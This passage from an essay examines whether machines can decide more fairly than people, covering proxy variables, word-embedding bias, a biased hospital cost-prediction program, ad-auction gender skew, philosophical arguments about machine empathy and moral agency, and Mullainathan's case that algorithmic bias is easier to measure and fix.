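Amazon's tool would not have needed a column for sex, because words on the résumé acted as proxies for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people from a certain postcode often fail to repay. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the bank will turn down many members of that group without knowing it.

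Such proxies do the most damage when the records are also skewed. Suppose supervisors have underrated women for years, and a company trains a model on their ratings after deleting the sex column. If nothing else in the data distinguishes women from men, the model cannot identify whose ratings were too low, so it spreads the penalty equally across men and women. But if colleges, hobbies and word choice reveal who is a woman, the model can reproduce the penalty almost exactly.

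A company could delete the proxies too, but many of them help it make accurate predictions. People in the postcode may have lower incomes and be more likely to default. The information scientist Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst concluded that the only sure way to avoid systematically disadvantaging a group was to make decisions about everyone less accurate.

Lenders still struggle to identify variables that stand in for race or sex. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, describes a mixture of expert review and ad hoc statistics, with some institutions keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables. The usual statistic is an average, such as the correlation between a feature and race, which can miss features that are rare but revealing. Few women put "women's chess club" on a résumé, so the phrase correlates only weakly with sex overall,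 even though almost everyone who lists it is a woman.

Sharma therefore flags a feature if any of its values is revealing enough. The cut-off has to depend on the size of the group. If π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times likelier members are than non-members to have the value, then the group's share among people with that value is

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

When B is 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the population but only 37% for a group that makes up 3%, although the evidence is equally strong. A lender who required a T of 95% for both groups would need a B of about 614 to flag a proxy for the smaller one, and would rarely find any.

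Sharma also proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. The length of a credit history, for instance, helps predict repayment but also reveals the borrower's age. Trimming its values can hide the age and still leave some useful information. In Sharma's tests on synthetic data and a public dataset, adjusted features kept some predictive value that deletion would have lost.

The method checks one feature at a time, so several features that look harmless separately could still reveal race together. Lenders also rarely know their borrowers' race and have to guess it, often from surnames and addresses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be unrelated to the guessed trait but still related to the real one. Text poses a similar problem. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) presents a way to remove hints of identity from written profiles, but warns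 that a smaller gap on a benchmark does not guarantee fairness in use.

### Associations in text

An employer today can give résumés to a general-purpose language model that has never seen the company's hiring records. The model can't learn prejudice from those records, but it has learned from an enormous amount of other human writing, which may also contain prejudice.

The classic evidence that ordinary writing carries prejudice predates these models and comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The main embedding they tested, GloVe, used 840 billion words of web text and gave each word 300 numbers.

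They compared the embedding with results from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Most people are faster when they have to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when they have to do the reverse. For the embedding, the researchers replaced speed with similarity. They scored each word *w* as

s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

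They then took the difference between the average scores of two sets of words, such as flowers and insects, and divided it by the standard deviation across all the words. The result cannot exceed 2. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the draft of the same work, give these effect sizes:

| Association | People | Word embedding |
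|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White American names pleasant, Black American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The effects in the two columns point in the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the first column reflects differences in people's reaction times and the second reflects differences among words. The table therefore does not show that the embedding was more sexist than people.

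The embedding also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. The same calculation produced both the fact about nurses and the slur about names, and people can't distinguish the two from the numbers alone. The draft therefore reserves the word "prejudice" for harmful associations, which people can recognise only if they know something about the society concerned. If that is right, no general-purpose routine could remove the prejudice and keep the knowledge.

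A program can associate a name with unpleasant words without making a decision about anyone. The researchers used names from a well-known field experiment, in which applicants with white names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with Black names, and found that the white names were also closer to pleasant words. But they only assumed that pleasantness could stand in for an invitation. Their example of how an association could affect a product is more convincing. If a simple program rated film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words, replacing a white name in a review with a Black one would lower its score.

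The draft's title says that language "necessarily" contains human biases, but the published title dropped the word. The evidence supports the milder version, since it shows that standard embeddings absorbed these associations, not that every system built on language must act on them. The draft points out that people don't always act on theirs, citing a laboratory study in which Implicit Association Test scores did not predict how well people cooperated. Narayanan, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, advised treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which ones are acceptable in use. Post-training now does something like this for language models, with results that vary by model and task.

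A learning system can also exaggerate the bias it learns. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found more gender bias in image-labelling models than in the pictures used to train them. This can happen when a model has to guess. If 70% of the people cooking in a set of pictures are women, a model that can't tell a cook's sex will make the fewest mistakes by answering "woman" every time, so 100% of its answers will be "woman".

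### Biases that people do not hold

Besides copying people's prejudices, language models can read a preference into human behaviour where there is none, as Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the two had the same value and that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who wanted more money would have made those choices, so they are not evidence of a preference for Tenits.

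The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They were more willing to take the sure sum if it was in Tenits, and the effect reversed when the researchers swapped the names. The effect was about as strong as in another study where people really had given up money to get their favourite currency. ChatGPT-4o's written answers showed that it had always inferred a human preference for Tenits.

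A similar error could occur in hiring, although Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test this. Suppose a model reads that a firm chose a man with 12 years' experience over a woman with 11, and a man with 28 years' experience over a woman with 26. The firm may care only about experience. A model that treated these choices like the ones about currencies would infer that the firm prefers men, and might start to favor men too.

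The models also copied behaviour that the text they were given identified as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. With no paper to read, ChatGPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. After it read the abstract of a paper reporting a human average of 1.96, its figure rose to 1.79. The researchers had instructed the model to answer using only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. In a separate study without that instruction, the models copied the behaviour of 43 people as readily as that of 10,583.

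These experiments are about money, and they put human behaviour in the prompt instead of the training data. Both models are also well behind current ones. The experiments therefore show one way bias can arise, but not that it causes racial or sexual discrimination. The effect was also partly avoidable. When ChatGPT-4o had to consider a list of lotteries together, it copied people's attitude to losses only where doing so did not lower the average payoff.

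### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can predict its target accurately for everyone and still be unfair if the target is a poor stand-in for what matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

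The researchers obtained the medical records and program scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

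The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a program that correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients would underestimate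 how ill they were.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the two were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual health, which no program knows in advance, so it overstates what a better program could achieve. The researchers therefore also trained new models that differed only in their target:

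| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. The program's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

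### Minimising cost

Even a sensible target can lead to unequal results if the system pursues it in a market where reaching some groups costs more than reaching others. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested an advertisement for information about careers in science and technology. A small careers website ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men seeing it 45% more often than women.

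Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), so a lack of interest does not explain why it reached fewer women. Women also used Facebook more than men, so they were not harder to find there. Lambrecht and Tucker checked whether the system had learned sexism from the countries where it operated, but the gap between the numbers of men and women reached was no larger where women had less education or fewer jobs. This check is weaker than the others because data on each measure of equality existed for only 42 to 90 of the countries.

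Their preferred explanation is that advertising to women costs more. Each time someone opens a page, advertisers compete in an automatic auction to appear on it. Suppose a shoe shop bids 30 cents to reach a woman and 10 cents to reach a man, while the careers website bids 20 cents for either. Only the man would see the careers advertisement. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women, with the difference concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. A possible reason comes from an online retailer's data, in which women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their basket.

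Lambrecht and Tucker could not see inside Facebook's system, and they call their evidence on price suggestive rather than conclusive. They found that men also saw more of the advertising on Google, Instagram and Twitter. In *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker told Scientific American that the same thing would happen with advertisements for housing, insurance or banking jobs. The tests date from the 2010s, and Facebook has since made the price data harder to collect.

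The obvious remedy was to run separate campaigns for men and women, with enough money behind each. Facebook rejected this because its rules against discrimination did not allow job advertisements that excluded either sex, and so the rules made it harder to give men and women the same opportunity.

### Unequal results without prejudice

A machine that copies people can pick up their evolved preferences. The advertising system may have had no such preferences, but it still showed the careers advertisement to fewer women than men. No advertiser had to dislike women for this to happen. Even without any evolved prejudice, the auction would show the advertisement to more men as long as it cost more to advertise to women.

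The hospital program falls in between. Its designers need not have had racial prejudice, but prejudice among doctors may have helped lower spending on Black patients. Amazon's tool could belong on either side, depending on why its models penalised women.

A person given the same goal as a machine might treat people no more fairly. A clerk who had to pick the patients with the highest expected bills would also pass over sick Black patients. Someone buying advertisements by hand on a budget of 20 cents a click would also reach more men. These unequal results are a fault of the goal, and they show that machines are less fair than people only if people would notice the problem and correct for it.

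Doctors at the hospital corrected little of the software's bias, although they could use patients' records and their own judgment as well as the scores when deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

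### Are these only faults of particular designs?

A defender of Dietrich can reply that all these machines were badly designed. Dietrich's claim is about what machines could be like, and a program from the 2010s that used cost as a measure of illness is little evidence about the best machine possible. The hospital case supports this reply, because changing the target removed most of the measured bias while the learning method stayed the same. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind are fixable.

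The reply works elsewhere only if designers have something better to predict. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests, which are much closer to health than a bill is, although people who see a doctor less often may have unrecorded illnesses. Courts have records of arrests, not crimes. Employers have ratings from supervisors who may be prejudiced, and they never find out how well the people they rejected would have done. Where no good record exists, changing the target may just replace one bias with another.

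Designers also have to catch problems they have not thought of. Amazon could neutralise "women's" once someone had noticed it, but many other words can hint at a person's gender. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) suggests that when a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the data, a better algorithm would only hide the problem, and the system that produced the data needs to change.

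Correcting the bias also requires someone willing to pay for it. Sharma notes an argument in American lending that a firm need not adopt a less discriminatory model if that model doesn't meet the firm's business objective. On that view, a lender could keep a model that turns down more Black applicants if the fairer alternative predicts defaults less accurately.

Making this reply also means giving up part of Dietrich's argument. If a machine is fair because people chose the right target, checked the records and paid for the corrections, then its fairness depends on their work and not just on the fact that it didn't evolve. Those people have the evolved preferences that Dietrich worries about. They may still succeed, since a designer can take time to examine a target, while a recruiter has to judge one applicant after another.

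For the reply to succeed, the machine only has to be fairer than the people who would otherwise decide. The hospital data allow a rough comparison. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients but chosen those with the worst predicted health, 29.2% of the enrolled patients would have been Black, and the group would have had 7.6% of all the active chronic conditions in the hospital's population. The patients actually enrolled had 3.3% of those conditions. But the doctors were working with scores from the flawed program and had to consider practical matters left out of the simulation, so nobody knows how they would have done without the program.

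## The argument that fairness needs moral feeling, not only the absence of bias

Some critics think a machine would still not be fair even if engineers removed every trace of prejudice from its data and gave it a sensible target. They say a fair person also cares about other people and notices what matters to them, and that evolution gave humans these capacities along with their prejudices. A machine that never evolved would lack these capacities too, unless someone built them in.

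In *Can robots be responsible moral agents*, Sharkey (2017) supports this view with the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of where morality came from. Mammals avoid pain and look after themselves. The brain chemistry of attachment, which involves oxytocin and vasopressin, extends that concern to their young and other close kin, so a mother feels anxious when her infant is in danger. Mammals also form wider relationships, in which exclusion and disapproval hurt, and they absorb the rules of their group. The human sense of justice grew out of all this. Churchland therefore traces concern for other people to the same preference for kin that Dietrich treats as a source of wrongdoing.

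Sharkey, a computer scientist, also cites an experiment in which capuchin monkeys worked for treats. A monkey that saw another get a better treat for the same work refused to cooperate further. This is weak evidence of a sense of justice. A fair judge has to object when somebody else gets the worse deal, whereas the monkey that protested had lost out itself and may just have wanted the better food.

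Even if human fairness did grow out of attachment, machines might acquire it in another way. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents*, separates Sharkey's claim that moral agency depends on emotions such as sympathy, shame and regret from the claim that only biological creatures can have emotions. Dietrich could accept the first claim and reject the second, since he thinks engineers can build sympathy into machines. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, point out that success would create a new problem, because a machine that could really feel might have moral standing of its own, and people would have created it to do their bidding.

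### Why an intelligent machine need not care

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out for itself that everyone matters. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so a very capable system could be as good at picking people from the manager's home town as at picking the best workers.

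Yudkowsky holds the same view and adds, in a statement that Caplan (2016) quotes, that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the theory that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. If the theory is true, a machine that came to judge discrimination wrong would have some motive to avoid it. The economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other claims too full of jargon to assess. Even if internalism is true, it might not help much, because a machine could predict perfectly what people call fair without judging anything to be fair itself, and the theory doesn't imply that such a machine has any motive to be fair.

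An experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield illustrates that a machine can understand a person's situation without helping them. *Can we program or train robots to be good* (Sharkey, 2017) describes a robot that could tell whether another robot, standing in for a person, was heading for the correct one of two shells. Using the same information, one version warned the "person" about a mistake, a second got to the correct shell first and blocked the way, and a third sent the "person" to the wrong shell. These were simple robots whose programmers chose the behaviour, so the experiment shows only that understanding without helping is possible.

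People often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, and some of their sympathy comes from feeling what they believe the other person feels. Yudkowsky argued in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that there is no reason to expect human sympathy in a machine that pursues some arbitrary goal, because it could model a person directly, without imagining itself in that person's position.

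*Against empathy-by-default* rejects the more hopeful idea that a machine with feelings about its own welfare would extend them to people because its welfare and theirs are similar. In its example, tofu and feta are similar in some ways, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta. Feelings about oneself would likewise stay separate from feelings about others unless a specific mechanism, such as the one that evolved in humans, connected them.

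The example is also a problem for Dietrich's Copernican turn, in which people extend their concern for themselves to others. Dietrich could answer that tofu and feta taste different, whereas my pain and yours do not differ in any relevant way. But a machine whose goal covers only its own welfare can ignore mine without being inconsistent.

This argument concerns what a machine would be like by default, but a hiring program without moral feeling can still make fair decisions if its designers give it an objective that leads to them. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Sharkey discusses, thinks robots will need empathy less than people do, because people use empathy to balance their own goals against social norms and robots have no tendency to be selfish.

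The argument from motivation applies to "fair" as a description of character, where a fair person tries to be fair even when nobody has told them how. A clerk told to pick the patients with the highest expected bills may notice that sick people are missing out and complain, but a program that predicts bills has no reason to. The argument does not show that a machine's decisions would fail a test such as equal treatment or equal error rates.

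### What an unfeeling judge might miss

A judge who wants to be fair can still be unfair if they overlook what matters in a case. Sharkey asks how robots could empathise with a person's distress if they can't experience any. She cites Bonnie Docherty, an opponent of autonomous weapons, who argues that people hold back from unjustified killing because they feel how serious it is to harm someone. Docherty also argues that a robot could not understand the value of the life it took.

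The same worry arises in less deadly settings. Suppose a man loses his benefits because he missed two appointments while his mother was dying. An official who has been through something similar may see at once that the penalty is unfair. A program that only counts missed appointments will treat him like someone who couldn't be bothered to come.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think better programming could not solve this problem. Danaher sets out their argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). They argue that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if people could reduce that judgment to a complete list of principles, which they think is impossible. They draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. If the benefits office added an exception for a dying parent,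 its rules would still not cover someone who missed an appointment because a neighbour's house was on fire.

Danaher replies that a machine may not need the list, because it can infer its own principles from sample cases. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare morality with the board game Go. People struggle to write down what makes an expert player, but programs became experts anyway. Language models have since made this reply much stronger, because they can respond to details in a claimant's letter that no programmer anticipated. However, a model that learns which excuses to accept from officials' past decisions will also learn whose excuses those officials believed.

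Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that no amount of training would make a machine moral. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning, although nobody would object to Adam using an app to calculate mortgage interest.

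Sparrow explains the difference with ideas from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone competent can do a calculation for someone else, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. Moral advice also gets its weight partly from the adviser's life, which is why the same words can be profound from one person and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow doubts that it could ever feel remorse.

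But Adam may seem shallow because he is a son handing over a decision about his own father. Bail decisions are not personal in that way. A defendant should get the same answer from any judge, so courts try to make judges interchangeable. Sparrow's argument has little force against a program that estimates whether a defendant will return to court, but it has more when someone must decide how much mercy a person deserves. He also concludes that the people who design or use a machine remain responsible for what it does, which may be a strong reason not to use one when the stakes are high.

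### Empathy has favourites too

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy often hinders a judge's perception, whereas the argument from perception assumes that it helps. Bloom defines empathy as feeling what one thinks another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark, and people empathize most readily with those who are close or similar to them.

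Bloom describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, who told people about a fatally ill ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for treatment. When the researchers asked only what to do, people tended to say she had to wait her turn. When they first asked people to imagine how she felt, people tended to move her up, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare without sharing their feelings.

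In Sharkey's account, the philosopher Jesse Prinz also considers empathy biased, and not very motivating. Psychopaths are often used to show what happens without empathy, but Prinz notes that they also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment, so their behaviour does not show that empathy is essential. Prinz still thinks moral judgment requires emotions such as anger and disapproval, and Bloom still sees a role for compassion, so neither concludes that a decision maker can do without feeling altogether. Their objections count against the claim that a fair judge needs empathy, but leave open whether a fair judge needs some other emotion.

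An official may need only to behave consistently to be fair. *A moral companion* cites a 1960s remark by Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, that drivers would prefer a traffic light to a policeman directing traffic because they could trust the light to be fair. MacIntosh (2017) goes much further, arguing that because people can design machines without human biases, they should automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as far as possible.

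A traffic light will hold up a driver who is taking an injured child to hospital, while a policeman would wave the car through. But he might also wave his friends through, so whether drivers are better off with the light depends on how often emergencies come up and how often policemen abuse their discretion. The argument from perception applies only if fairness means giving people what their circumstances call for, and not just following the same rule for everyone.

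### Fair decisions and fair people

Purves and his co-authors accept that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a person. Danaher gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20% of the time and a weapon with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. It seems perverse to prefer the soldier, but Purves and his co-authors argue that anyone who kills in war must act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do. They compare the machine to a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. They accept, however, that a machine could be so much better in other respects that it would be right to use it.

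A similar case would be a judge who despises a minority but always gives its members the correct sentence because he fears being overruled. Many people would want him removed even if they were sure he would never give a wrong sentence. That reaction does not carry over easily to machines, because a machine of the kind Purves and his co-authors describe has no motive, and a defendant might reasonably find that less insulting than a bad one.

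Another example, which Sharkey takes from Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, compares an automatic door with a person who holds a door open for someone carrying a package. Only the person deserves praise, but whoever is carrying the package gets through either way. "Fair" can similarly describe a person who deserves credit or a decision that treats people properly. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel no pleasure or pain. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her argument, people outraged by racist results from Google's image software blamed its makers, not the algorithm. If Véliz is right, a program cannot deserve credit for being fair, but its decisions could still be fairer than a recruiter's.

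### When favouring someone is right

Some favouritism, such as a father's for his own children, seems right. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the man has had "one thought too many" if he first reasons that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. His wife might hope that he would save her simply because she is his wife. Williams thought that such attachments give people a reason to go on living, and that people cannot always wait for impartial approval before acting on them. Adam's decision about his father is similar. A son who only counted one life against three, as an impartial machine would, would seem cold.

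Peter Singer holds that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's, but he does not ask parents to love all children equally. He argued in *One World* (2002) that children do better when their own parents love them, so there are impartial reasons to approve of parental love. The same reasoning does not support favouring one's own race. Singer and Bernard Williams disagree about whether love needs this kind of justification, but neither view justifies a recruiter who turns down applicants because they are Black, so their dispute has little bearing on fairness in public office.

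Some favouring in public life is harder to classify as fair or unfair. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) consider a machine adviser with a built-in rule against racial discrimination, but whose user wants to give preference to minority-owned businesses. The adviser should object if fairness means equal treatment, but objecting would obstruct fairness if it includes making up for past discrimination. Engineers who remove every preference based on race have therefore chosen the equal-treatment view.

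### Whether machines would reason better

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, quote Dietrich as an example of the view that machines would be better than people at moral reasoning. They reply that "better" requires a standard, which they take to mean objective moral truths that people are able to know. Philosophers dispute whether there are any. Without such a standard, they argue, a machine's consistency is no advantage, since it might be consistently wrong.

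Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a tree, killing its passenger, or kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but the car might have time to weigh the moral considerations, and they think weighing them is better than not. They say this argument assumes nothing about objective moral truth. It does assume that the car weighs the right considerations, but people can agree on which those are without agreeing on what makes them right. An employer and an applicant can likewise agree that identical applications should get the same answer, and check whether they do. The objection is more serious when people disagree about the standard, as they do over which measure of fairness a court should use.

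van Wynsberghe and Robbins also point to philosophers who consider emotion a necessary part of moral judgment. Formosa and Ryan respond that people may need emotions to decide well, but that machines could work differently, and that emotions also lead people astray. They add that engineers can program something that does the job of guilt without the feeling. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a military robot with a module that tightens the limits on its behaviour in response to the results of its actions. A hiring program could become more cautious in the same way after each wrongful rejection, but only if someone recorded the rejection as wrongful. A recruiter who feels uneasy about turning someone down may go back and find a mistake that nobody had thought to record.

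The last objection from van Wynsberghe and Robbins is that people who leave moral decisions to machines could lose the ability to make them. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously and want people to be careful about which decisions they hand over. But they think it would be perverse to reject better decisions just so humans can keep making worse ones. They also say people would still get practice from their relationships and from choosing how to live. That practice may not be enough for judges. If software handled all the routine bail hearings, the judges who review the unusual cases would have little experience of ordinary ones.

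## The argument that machine bias is easier to measure and correct than human bias

Someone can accept that machines pick up prejudice from data and have no moral feeling, and still prefer them to people. A hiring program might start out as prejudiced as a recruiter but become fairer than the recruiter after a few rounds of testing and repair. This argument does not depend on where human prejudice comes from, so it would still hold if Dietrich were wrong about evolution.

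The argument's best-known defender is the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. He worked on two of the most cited studies of racial bias, the field experiment in which white names brought 50% more interviews and the study of the hospital program that used cost as a measure of illness. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares what it took to uncover the bias in each case and what anyone could do about it afterwards.

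### Testing people and testing programs

The field experiment took months. Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand wrote fictitious résumés, collected job advertisements every day, faxed applications and set up voicemail numbers for employers to call. Studying the hospital program was a statistical exercise, which Mullainathan compares to asking the program hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a given patient.

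The number of questions matters because small biases are hard to detect in small samples. Gao and colleagues could detect a callback gap of about two points because, with some 24,000 pairs of candidates, chance alone would rarely shift the figure by more than 0.3 points. If researchers sent 100 pairs to one employer with the same preference, chance could easily shift it by four or five points, and the employer might look unbiased or even biased the other way. This is one reason Mullainathan's experiment could show that employers discriminated on average but not which firms did. A recruiter who received thousands of matching résumés would also realize it was a test.

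Checking people's predictions can take even longer. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which New Jersey judges wrote down how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the judges' predictions correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with what the defendants had done. Researchers can run a new program on old cases and compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes the same day, although the records may be biased.

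Measuring and correcting a program's bias requires access to the program. Anyone can test a public language model, but hiring programs are usually hidden from public view, and applicants may not know that an employer uses one. Experts say this is one reason there are few lawsuits over such software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

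The most prominent of those lawsuits is against Workday, which sells recruiting software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that every one of them rejected him. Nearly three years later, his lawyers told the court that they were still waiting for Workday's "bias audit documents, data and analysis".

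The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) shows that Workday and Mobley's lawyers both contributed to the delay. Workday did not dispute that it still had documents to hand over. But Mobley's lawyers had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers, despite having had a list of them for three months, and appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unread for several months.

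Access alone would not have been enough, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, although more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Leaving a protected trait out of the records can make it harder to tell whether a program discriminates.

Mullainathan recognised that his argument depended on access to companies' data. He wanted companies to store the data they use to build and test their programs, much as financial firms keep records of their transactions, and he wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine that data. He wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked such regulation, and in 2021 he and Ludwig still complained that the rules gave companies little incentive to build programs well. Since then the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the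 federal agency for discrimination at work, has deleted its guidance on AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### Stated goals and hidden reasons

Designers have to specify exactly what a model should predict and how much each kind of mistake counts. In 2018, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this exposes trade-offs between competing values. For instance, a court might tell its designers to count one needless detention as equal to five missed court dates, and people could then dispute that number. Judges make the same trade-off without stating it, and Mullainathan thinks explanations of one's own behaviour are unreliable because people construct them afterwards.

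This advantage is smaller with a language model. Its developers trained it for general use, and an employer may add only a sentence or two about the job. Nobody specified a target for hiring. Knowing all this may not explain why the model turned down a particular applicant, because the decision came from calculations with billions of numbers that no one chose individually.

Researchers can detect unequal treatment without understanding a machine's calculations, as Gao and colleagues did. Correcting it is harder, as Amazon found with its résumé tool. People affected by a decision may also want a reason for it, and Ludwig and Mullainathan mention defendants who could not see inside the "black boxes" that helped decide their cases. A judge would offer an explanation, though it might not be accurate.

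### Repairing programs and changing people

When Mullainathan was a child, his family moved from India to Los Angeles and soon afterward had their portrait taken at a department store. Their faces were barely visible in the photos because the equipment was calibrated for white skin. He argues that it is much easier to fix a camera like that than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The hospital program was like the camera in this respect, since changing its target removed most of the measured bias. Many health systems accepted his team's offer of free help in replacing similar programs.

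He contrasts this with implicit bias training, which tries to make people aware of prejudices they don't notice. He says the training "appears to have a modest impact at best", but gives no figures.

Rules for human decision makers have also had problems. Starting in the 1970s, American states and the federal government introduced sentencing guidelines, partly to make sentences depend less on the judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the guidelines may have just moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charges and negotiate the plea bargains that produce 90 to 95% of convictions.

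But an institution can make fairer decisions without making anyone less prejudiced. An employer can hide applicants' names from recruiters, although other details may still suggest race or sex. It can also have two people assess each application separately. The case for programs is therefore weaker when they are compared with a well-designed human procedure than with a recruiter who has taken a training course. Some human institutions may already do fairly well. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that studies of parole, unlike those of bail, do not consistently find substantial racial discrimination.

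Repairs to software can also stop working, so a repaired program still needs regular testing. Vendors replace their models, and a test of last year's version may not apply to the new one. *How Algorithms Can Fight Bias Instead of Entrench It*, in Behavioral Scientist, points out that even an unchanged program may have a bias that people recognise only when circumstances change drastically.

### Consistent decisions and repeated mistakes

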